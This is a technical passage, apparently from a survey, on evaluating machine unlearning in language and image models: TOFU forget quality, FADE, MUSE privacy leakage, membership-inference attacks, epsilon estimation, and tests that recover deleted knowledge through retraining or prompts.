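TOFU's measure of removal, *forget quality*, starts from a *truth ratio* for each question in the forget set. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. GPT-4 reworded the correct answer as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and wrote five false versions of that sentence, such as one that names romance. Let $P$ be the length-adjusted answer probability from the previous section, $\tilde{a}$ the reworded answer and $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ the false ones. The truth ratio is

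$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i)}{P(\tilde{a})}.$$

If the true answer has a probability of 0.8 per token and the false ones average 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. A model that wasn't trained on data about the author is unlikely to give historical fiction a much higher probability than romance, so its ratios tend to be closer to 1. Maini and colleagues use a reworded version of the true answer because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

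The experimenter computes the ratio for every forget-set question, in the unlearned model and in the reference model. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the widest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|.$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is that p-value, so higher is better, and the usual threshold is 0.05. With $n$ questions per model, the formula in the TOFU paper amounts to

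$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

The test gives sensible results in easy cases. Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained without 2, 10 or 20 of the authors in the dataset and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forget-set questions. When they compared a Llama-2-7B reference model with the original model on 400 questions, the p-value was $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.33.

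### The same gap with more questions

Because $n$ is in the exponent, forget quality depends on both the size of the forget set and the similarity of the models. The table gives the formula's results for forget sets of different sizes.

| Questions per model | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level | Forget quality if the gap is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | about 1 |
| 40 (2 TOFU authors) | 0.30 | 0.81 |
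| 200 (10 authors) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 400 (20 authors) | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A gap of 0.15 looks like excellent unlearning when the test uses 40 questions, but like clear failure when it uses 400. Even the gap of 0.33 between the reference model and a model that had unlearned nothing would only just fail on 40 questions, with a p-value of 0.026. The smaller test therefore takes a large difference to fail. It can still catch poor methods, since none of the four that Maini and colleagues tried on the two-author forget set reached the p-value of 0.05 needed to pass.

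Recent papers still use the measure, sometimes on even fewer questions. *TULIP* (2026) applies it to the 20 questions about a single sales contract, where only a gap above 0.43 would count as significant. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes forget quality as a measure of whether the two models' behaviour on the forget set is "statistically indistinguishable". However, a high p-value means only that these questions did not reveal a difference, either because there is none or because there were too few questions to find it. For example, an observed gap of 0.15 on 40 questions is compatible with a true gap of either zero or 0.25.

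To show that two models are equivalent, an experimenter would have to state the largest acceptable gap in advance and ask enough questions to rule out a larger one. Forget quality has no such margin. Reporting $D$ with a confidence interval would help, since $D$, unlike the p-value, doesn't shrink towards zero just because the forget set is larger.

Adding more questions would not fix two other problems with the test. It pools the ratios and ignores which question produced each one, so a model that gave correct answers to the wrong half of the questions could match the reference curve exactly. It also uses questions as data points to compare one unlearned model with one reference model, whereas the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition of unlearning compares distributions of models.

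Maini and colleagues also point out that a model that produces gibberish may give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities, and so get ratios like those of the reference model. They use a separate score for general usefulness to detect such models. This works if the model produces gibberish everywhere, but not if it does so only on the forget set.

### The wording of the true answer

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the true answer goes into the ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03 after unlearning, yet the model still gave some of the deleted answers word for word, including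 that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the researchers used the original answers instead of the rewordings, the same unlearned model's score fell to −31.05.

A score of −5.03 is still well below the 5% threshold, so anyone applying the test strictly would have rejected this model. Reading the rise from −20.73 as progress in forgetting would be a mistake.

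This is the reverse of the leak about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, where only the original sentence had become improbable. Here the probabilities of the rewordings had become similar to the reference model's, while the original sentences remained very likely. An evaluation with one fixed answer per question can miss either failure, and adding a few more answers helps only if they include a wording the model is still likely to produce.

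### Comparing everything the models might answer

Cho and colleagues propose a measure without fixed answers, which they call FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). For each question $x$, they sample 100 answers from the reference model and 100 from the unlearned model, and compute the probability of every answer under both. With $p_R$ for the reference model and $p_U$ for the unlearned model,

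$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_R}\left[\log\frac{p_R(y \mid x)}{p_U(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_U}\left[\log\frac{p_U(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The sum is zero only if the unlearned model and the reference model give every answer the same probability. It is large if either model would hardly ever produce the other's answers. Reference models trained with different random seeds also differ somewhat, so Cho and colleagues use the distance between two such models as the target for unlearning.

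None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to the target. NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that often produced refusals, levelled off far from it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the reference as unlearning went on.

For example, one question asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. Three reference models that had never seen the answer gave the plausible guess "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The probability of that guess was about one in 900 million after unlearning with DPO, and about one in ten trillion after NPO. The reference models also differed from each other. "A professional videographer" had a probability of 30% in one and less than 0.2% in another, but such differences were much smaller than those between the reference models and the unlearned models.

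*Inverted hinge loss* (IHL) had near-perfect forget quality on the 20-author forget set and preserved the model's general usefulness. In the published example, however, the model answers the question about the father's profession by repeating the word "the". The usefulness score in TOFU can't detect this failure because the model broke down only on questions about the deleted authors.

The researchers found the same pattern in image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures in 50 artistic styles and then used four methods to remove Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. Calculating the exact probability of an image takes too much computation, so they approximated FADE from the models' errors in removing noise from images. For Van Gogh, the distance was 1.92 between two reference models and 108.2 between the original model and a reference model. After unlearning with EDiff, the distance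 from a reference model was 327.8, even though a classifier failed to recognise the style in 98% of the images. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the reference models produced images in a wrong but consistent style, with brown and blue colours and wavy backgrounds. EDiff's images had hardly any style, so an observer could tell that someone had removed Van Gogh.

FADE is a better test of indistinguishability than forget quality, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge is left. It placed a model produced by gradient ascent further from the reference than a model that could still answer every question. The distance was real, but much of it came from the gradient ascent model endlessly repeating "narratives". Refusals also raise the score, because reference models tend to guess. A low FADE doesn't guarantee that the knowledge has been removed, either. The bilingual model in *Distillation Robustifies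 Unlearning* gave nearly the same output probabilities as its reference model but relearned Korean much faster.

### Membership inference and MUSE's privacy score

A hospital might remove a patient's record from a diagnostic model. If someone can tell from the new model that the record was once in the training data, they may learn that the patient had the disease, even if the model never reproduces any of the record. *Membership inference* tests whether a record was in the training data. Models usually have a lower loss on their training examples than on new ones, so the simplest attack flags every example whose loss falls below some threshold as a training example.

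*MUSE* uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable tokens of a text. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer very surprising tokens. Lee and colleagues apply the attack to the forget set and to a *holdout set* of similar texts that the model has never seen. They summarise the result as an AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. In *MUSE*, it is the probability that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout text. An AUC near 0 means that the forget set still looks familiar, 0.5 means no overall difference, and 1 means that every forget-set text looks stranger than text the model has never seen. The privacy-leakage score compares this with the reference model:

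$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}} \times 100\%.$$

Dividing by the reference value accounts for differences between the forget and holdout sets that are unrelated to training. For the news articles, the reference AUC was 0.47. The table shows some of the results, with the AUC that each score implies and the model's score on questions about the articles it should have kept.

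| Model | PrivLeak | Implied AUC | Retain-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 0% | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 108.1% | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 105.8% | 0.97 | 40.5 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting on the retain set | −95.8% | 0.02 | 45.4 |

The scores above 100% show that a method can also make a model forget too much. If the model assigns a text a far lower probability than any ordinary unseen text, an attacker can identify it as easily as one with an unusually high probability. Plain gradient ascent had the best privacy score of the eight methods on the news articles because it had damaged the model so badly that all text was equally improbable. Like forget quality, the privacy score means little without evidence that the model still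 works.

*GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80% for its own method on the news articles, compared with more than 100% for NPO and gradient difference. That difference is large enough to matter, but smaller ones may not be, since *EvoMU* (2026) notes that Min-K% Prob can depend on which texts are in the evaluation split and vary a good deal between random samples.

### What an average can hide

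A perfect attack is possible even when the AUC is 0.5. If half of the forget set looks more familiar than every holdout text and the other half looks stranger than every holdout text, a random forget-set text looks stranger than a random holdout text exactly half the time, so the AUC is 0.5. If the reference AUC is also 0.5, PrivLeak is zero. Yet an attacker who flags the texts at both extremes identifies the entire forget set with no false positives.

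Accuracy can also conceal a serious leak. Imagine an attack on one person's record that comes out positive for 10% of models that have unlearned the record and for 1% of reference models. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on the two groups, is

$$\frac{10\% + 99\%}{2} = 54.5\%,$$

hardly better than tossing a coin. But among 1,000 models of each kind, the attack comes out positive for 100 unlearned models and only 10 reference models. A positive result is therefore ten times as likely if the record was once in the training data. Putting these rates into the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition gives

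$$0.10 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.01 + \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Even with a generous $\delta$ of 0.05, it must be at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Both bounds are far above the $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 given as a strong guarantee in the first section. This is why privacy researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate alongside accuracy.

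### A separate attack for each example

A common attack applies the same confidence threshold to every example, which works poorly because examples differ in difficulty. A model may label a typical picture of a dog correctly with 95% confidence even if it never trained on that picture, while 60% confidence on a strange picture may be enough to indicate that it did train on it. Any single threshold would then misclassify at least one of the two pictures.

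*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) presents U-LiRA, an attack that makes a separate rule for each example. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the target model. The attacker trains some of them on the example and then makes them unlearn it, and trains the others without it. For each shadow model, the attacker records the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the example's correct label, rescaled as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then fits a bell curve to each group's values. Finally, the attacker checks which curve makes the target model's value more likely.

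The researchers trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and had each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, half used as shadow models and half as targets. Without unlearning, both U-LiRA and a standard attack that applies one rule to all examples were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and one that makes the network sparse, the standard attack's accuracy fell below 55%, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the standard attack's. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the standard attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing a method, but not for telling people that their data are safe.

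Unlearning also increased the privacy risk for people who had not asked for their data to be removed. U-LiRA's confidence that an example had been in the training data rose for nearly 70% of the retain set after unlearning with a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. A plausible reason is that the extra training on the retain set makes the model memorise it more.

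Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 planted examples (random strings, invented private details and false answers). After further training on the data to be kept, U-LiRA was still right about the private details and false answers at least 80% of the time. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes, then became easy to detect again because the model had made them too improbable. Each curve used only 10 shadow models, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but 80% is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

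RULI, an attack from *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025), makes two changes. First, it targets examples that the original model had memorised strongly and hides them among examples that model had barely memorised. Second, it measures privacy, or what an outsider can learn, separately from *efficacy*, or how closely the unlearning method imitates retraining. An outsider sees only the unlearned model, so for privacy RULI compares that model's outputs on unlearned examples with its outputs on examples it never trained on. For efficacy, RULI compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of models trained without the example.

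The table shows the privacy results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Examples attacked | Accuracy | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 53.32% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Strongly memorised | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Strongly memorised | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Most of the increase comes from the choice of examples, not from the new attack. Neither attack finds much on random examples. People with unusual records have the most to lose from a leak, and a random sample will contain few of them. But these figures describe the most exposed examples, so they should not be treated as averages.

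The distinction between privacy and efficacy matters most for the method that makes the network sparse. RULI could barely identify which strongly memorised examples the method had unlearned (54.4% accuracy), but it distinguished the method's outputs from those of retrained models 81.1% of the time. That might be acceptable to a company worried only about outsiders, but it should not be to one that has promised the equivalent of retraining.

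Naderloui and colleagues also had two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, unlearn seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text. RULI identified up to 54% of the unlearned sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 250 sequences, a 1% rate is only two or three mistakes, so it is a rough estimate. The researchers say such attacks may be impractical on production-scale language models.

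### Estimating epsilon from hundreds of models

The 2023 unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS came closer than any of these tests to measuring unlearning as it is formally defined. Entrants had to remove the influence of some people's data from a model that estimates age from photographs. The organisers received 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams and allowed each method roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

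Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, explain the scoring. For each photograph in the forget set, the organisers collected the rescaled probability of the correct answer from $N$ unlearned models and $N$ reference models. They then tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart. Some used a single threshold. Others used two thresholds and separated values in the middle from values at either end, which catches the kind of leak that an AUC of 0.5 can hide. Each rule has a false-positive rate (FPR) and a false-negative rate (FNR), and gives the estimate

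$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1 - \delta - \text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1 - \delta - \text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

The attack with 10% true positives and 1% false positives has an FNR of 0.90. With $\delta = 0$, the two terms are $\log 1.1$ and $\log 10$, and the estimate is again 2.3.

The organisers kept the largest estimate for each photograph, since unlearning should withstand the strongest attack. They converted this estimate to points, which halved with each additional 0.5 in $\varepsilon$, and averaged the points over the forget set. They then reduced the score of any model that was less accurate than the reference models on the retain set or on new photographs. The method with the best forgetting score before this reduction removed 99% of the weights, and the reduction lowered its score more than any other method's.

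These estimates are not guarantees. Taking the largest of many noisy values pushes $\hat{\varepsilon}$ up, while a stronger attack might find a difference that one or two thresholds miss. The estimates are more useful for ranking methods, and the ranking held up when the researchers varied the procedure. Several leading entries beat established methods, although the entrants had been optimising for this score. Comparing average accuracy on the forget set, which is more common, was a poor substitute because methods with similar accuracy gaps got very different forgetting scores.

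The procedure requires a lot of computation. In the competition, the organisers trained 512 reference models and ran each method 512 times on a single original model. Using only one original model was a shortcut that underrated one of the leading methods. The most rigorous version requires 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new reference models in each of 20 repetitions, or 40,960 training runs. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reused the score, but on the small CIFAR image datasets, because licensing restrictions had made the original photographs inaccessible.

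Triantafillou and colleagues recognize that if checking an unlearned model takes far more computation than retraining it, the company might as well retrain. Checking a method once and then relying on it for later requests would reduce the computation per request, but only if the method's performance carries over to new data. When the researchers applied the leading entries to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no adjustment, only some of them still beat the established methods. For large language models, Maini and colleagues thought even 500 models would require too much computation, so forget quality compares just two.

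## Attempts to recover the deleted knowledge

Only further training revealed that the bilingual model still held Korean in its weights. *Recovery tests* build on this result. The tester trains an unlearned model a little more, or searches for a prompt that gets it to answer, and then asks about the deleted material again. If the knowledge returns, and neither the training nor the prompt could have supplied it, it must have been in the weights all along.

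Many testers train the model on part of the forget set and count the steps or examples it needs before it performs well again. Fast recovery can suggest that the model still had the knowledge, but it is hard to tell because the training itself teaches those facts. Deeb and Roger object that the count has no reliable baseline, so it can't separate remembering from learning anew. They designed a test that never shows the model the facts it will be asked about.

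### Training on some facts and testing on others

The test requires a set of independent facts. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone guess that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975. The developers of an unlearning method apply it to the whole set. The tester then trains the unlearned model on a subset $T$ and measures its accuracy on the remaining facts, $V$. Training on $T$ can undo a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, but it can't teach the model the facts in $V$. High accuracy on $V$ therefore means that the weights still contain information about the answers, so the facts have not been removed under the mutual-information definition.

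Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions left after aggressive removal of near-duplicates. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", and they first had to teach it to the model by fine-tuning. In each test, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. For MMLU, they put whole subject areas into $T$ or $V$, so that the model trained on some subjects and answered questions about another.

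They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on every wrong answer to each question. The methods worked on plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of asking for it. The main result is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

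For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when the method reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Allowing a larger loss of accuracy did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining on some of the years restored high accuracy on the others.

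The ratio doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 61.6%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model would still have regained 81% of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

The results were different for the birthdays, where RMU again had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so a rate near 35% doesn't mean that a third of the knowledge came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate how well a method works on pretrained ones. They had only one fine-tuned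 dataset, and a later section compares other evidence.

In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining recovered the birthdays after all three methods. A few names in the birthday data appeared more than once, with different years. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods, reversing the conclusion about those two.

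### Checking that the test can find hidden knowledge

A recovery test should succeed on a model that is known to contain the facts. Deeb and Roger built such a model by training the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, then applying gradient difference to the second half only. This left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. They also used gradient difference to preserve other random birthdays, so the model could not stop answering all questions of this kind. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. Training on $T$ quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

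The test also worked on a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Retraining reached the same accuracy as on the original model, but only after a longer search for suitable training settings. A tester who stopped the search earlier might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Deeb and Roger list several limits of the test. It takes much more computation than asking the model questions, because it requires many training runs. It can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might not expose the others. The test requires facts that provide no information about each other, which rules out abilities such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. Finally, removal is a stricter standard than safety may require, since a model could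 in principle be safe if the knowledge were hard enough to reach. They prefer the stricter standard because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard knowledge was to reach.

### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many recovery tests put new information into the model, which researchers then mistake for old knowledge. If so, researchers have judged some unlearning methods too harshly.

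The researchers first tested Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, so it had never seen the dataset's fictional authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the resulting 2,000. Accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other authors. Since the model had no knowledge of those authors to recover, the fine-tuning must have taught it something else that helped, such as patterns in how GPT-4 invents authors or in how the wrong options differ from the right one. If an unlearned model had made the same gain, a tester could easily have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

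TOFU's reference models have a related weakness. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a considerable share of their answers still contained the deleted knowledge, including some that seemed hard to guess. The paper attributes this to similarities between the authors to keep and the authors to forget. Given both findings, a recovery test on TOFU has to measure how much a model without the knowledge would gain.

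### Whether a prompt can carry the answers

Prompts can also supply information. One recovery test that Feng and colleagues examine uses an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that makes the unlearned model answer WMDP's biology questions when it precedes them. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, such strings raised accuracy to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and roughly 1,300 four-option questions, the string can hold

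$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

while the answers take up

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string is long enough to contain the answers, and Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the prompt recovers old knowledge or supplies new knowledge.

The second figure is too high, and correcting it helps their case. A model with no information can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. By a standard result in information theory, 55% accuracy on four equally likely options requires at least about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in all, and the string can hold almost four times that.

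But a capacity calculation only shows what is possible. It doesn't show that the string contains any answers, or that a language model could read 1,300 answers out of 100 odd tokens. Any answers in the string would have to come from the example questions or from the models used in the search. The search used fewer than ten of the questions, so if the questions are independent, the examples reveal nothing about the other 1,290 or so. Anything that comes from the unlearned model's weights counts as real recovery. But some of the original model's knowledge could also enter the string, because the search favours strings that make the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original's. This could happen only through the original model's reaction to a handful of questions, and a tester could prevent it by not using that model in the search.

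To support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to find a string that worked well on that model. When they put the string before the questions given to the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the test, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, a gain of about 180 questions. They take this as a sign that the string injected knowledge. It could equally have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew, since small models often do badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Comparing this string with one found by searching on the ordinary model would help to separate the two explanations.

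### Recovery in one format only

The scoring method matters as much here as it did for ordinary questions. With a search-generated string in front of the question, an unlearned Zephyr-7B model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The string restored almost all of the original model's accuracy in choosing letters but improved written answers little. Retraining after NPO unlearning similarly led to recovery when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by the probabilities of the answer texts.

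Another comparison of unlearning methods used a memorisation test, which measures how short a prompt can be and still make the model produce the right answer. Whether NPO appeared to work depended on the answer format. Compared with the original model, the success rate after NPO was lower when the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, but higher when it had to write the answer. RMU reduced the success rate in both cases.

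Feng and colleagues argue that recovery in one format is not enough to conclude that the information is in the model. That seems too strong if their only objection is the format. If a model answers more than half of the four-option questions correctly and the test didn't supply the information, the weights must have. The format matters more for judging risk, because a model that can only recognise the right option may be of little use to someone who wants written instructions. Most of Deeb and Roger's evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, so it is stronger on whether information survives than on whether the model could explain it.

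Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these experiments. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. *Downstream task awareness* means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They recommend that testers state how much information a test may inject, report leakage for every answer format, and use memorisation tests as an additional check, in which a positive result counts as failure but a negative one is inconclusive. They tried few unlearning methods and only academic datasets, so their results show that such errors can occur, but not how often they occur in published work.

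### What a never-trained model recovers

The simplest way to check whether retraining teaches a model the answers is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, six points above guessing, and part of that gap is probably luck because they reported the best of many runs. Training on $T$ therefore can't explain how the model with the hidden birthdays returned to 83%.

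No such control exists for the pretrained facts, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without them. The evidence there depends on the facts used for retraining being independent of those used for testing. That evidence is good for the years of unrelated events and for MMLU, where retraining and testing covered different subjects. For WMDP, it depends on how well the filter removed overlapping questions. Overlap that the filter missed is unlikely to explain a recovery rate of 88% or more, but it might explain a difference of a few points between two methods.

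Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) had classifiers unlearn individual pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. They then trained the classifiers on the retain set alone. After many of the unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, although the classifiers had not seen them again. A classifier retrained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50%, so the other 50 percentage points must have come from the original training.

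In other settings, the control model improves too, and the tester has to subtract its gain. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) do this in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, a study of knowledge-graph embeddings, which are models that store facts such as "this person was born in that city" and rank possible new ones. Facts in a graph often predict each other, so a reference model trained without a fact may work it out from later training on its neighbours. For a score $s$ on the forget set, their measure is

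$$\text{leakage} = (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})_{\text{unlearned}} - (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})_{\text{reference}},$$

where both models receive identical further training that includes no forgotten fact. One existing method, GraphDPO, initially ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the reference model did. After ordinary updates with other true facts, it had regained, beyond what the reference model gained, about as much as it had removed.

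*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tested classifiers that had unlearned a whole category of pictures. After the researchers adjusted the final layer using only synthetic data, several classifiers could recognise the category again. A classifier that has never seen a category can still have features that help recognise it, so the researchers compared each result with a control, a classifier retrained without that category. Only some of the unlearning methods left more to recover than the control had, so for the other methods, recovery was not evidence that the classifier had retained knowledge of the category.

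Papers also calculate "recovery" with different formulas, which makes their percentages hard to compare. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides one unlearned model's gain by another's. Suppose retraining raises accuracy from 30% to 60% in an unlearned model, from 30% to 50% in a rival unlearned model and from 27% to 32% in a reference model, while the original model stays at 65%. The table also includes a method that left the original model unchanged.

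| Measure | Unlearned model | Method that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger's recovery rate | 92% | 100% |
| Fazel and colleagues' leakage | 25 points | −5 points |
| Recovery rate in *Layered Unlearning* | 150% | 0% |

An unlearning method that does nothing gets the worst possible result on the first measure. It looks excellent on the other two because they measure how much knowledge the model regains, and a model that never lost the knowledge has nothing to regain. Gains can only be interpreted alongside the score before retraining.

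### Why harmless training brings knowledge back

In *benign relearning*, a model recovers deleted knowledge after training on data that doesn't contain it. Feng and colleagues cite an example from Łucki and colleagues, in which an RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on WMDP biology. Training on a handful of samples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, two points below the original model. The model answered more than 400 additional questions correctly, far more than it could have learned to answer from a few harmless texts.

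The harmless text's similarity to the forgotten subject seems to explain less of the recovery than BLUR, a benchmark from 2025, suggested. BLUR sorted training texts by how closely they related to that subject, and the closest texts restored the most knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in that comparison. The sets of texts differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did.

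They then tested another explanation, the shared form of sentences. A Llama 2 model first unlearned ten TOFU authors. The test asked for the authors' full names, for example the name of the one born in Kuwait City on a given date. One training set asked other things about the same authors, and its answers often included the very names that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured similarity by the number of single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one text into the other:

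$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

On average, the questions about different authors were closer to the test questions (0.45) than the questions about the same authors were (0.23). Training on them also restored more names with all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, many steps of training on questions about the same authors restored nothing, while a few steps on the similarly worded questions restored forgotten names.

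The names seem to have been recoverable because unlearning suppressed the words before them more than the names themselves. TOFU's answers follow fixed patterns, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City is ...", and each pattern occurs many times in the forget set. As unlearning went on, the loss rose faster on the pattern than on the name at the end, and the model largely lost the sentence that leads up to the name. Training on other authors' names restored that sentence, which let the model produce the deleted names again.

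This account also suggests a remedy, which is to reword the questions in the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. When the researchers did this, the loss rose about equally on patterns and names, and after enough unlearning, the same retraining no longer brought any names back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge: its ROUGE score on the retain set was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the model that had unlearned the original wording. However, the retraining questions still had the old wording, so they no longer resembled the forget set. A harder test would use retraining questions that match the reworded ones.

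TOFU's rigid wording probably makes the effect of shared form unusually large. The evidence from BLUR is weaker because its similarity scores all lie between 0.18 and 0.23, a range too narrow to explain much. Topic still matters in some settings. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training on a few samples related to the forget set fully restored WMDP knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that training on one text changes the model's predictions for another to the extent that the two texts push the weights in similar directions, which may happen because they share a form or a subject. The theory covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning.

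The choice of harmless data can decide the outcome of a recovery test. Feng and colleagues found that models usually needed fewer examples to recover when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who doesn't know how the developers unlearned the material may therefore choose the wrong data and recover nothing.

### The speed of relearning as a score

Many papers train the unlearned model on the forget set itself and report how fast it relearns. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn this into a single number. Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the loss on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning and $\mathcal{L}_*$ the loss of a model that has learned it fully. The score adds up the gap over $K$ steps:

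$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} (\mathcal{L}_t - \mathcal{L}_*).$$

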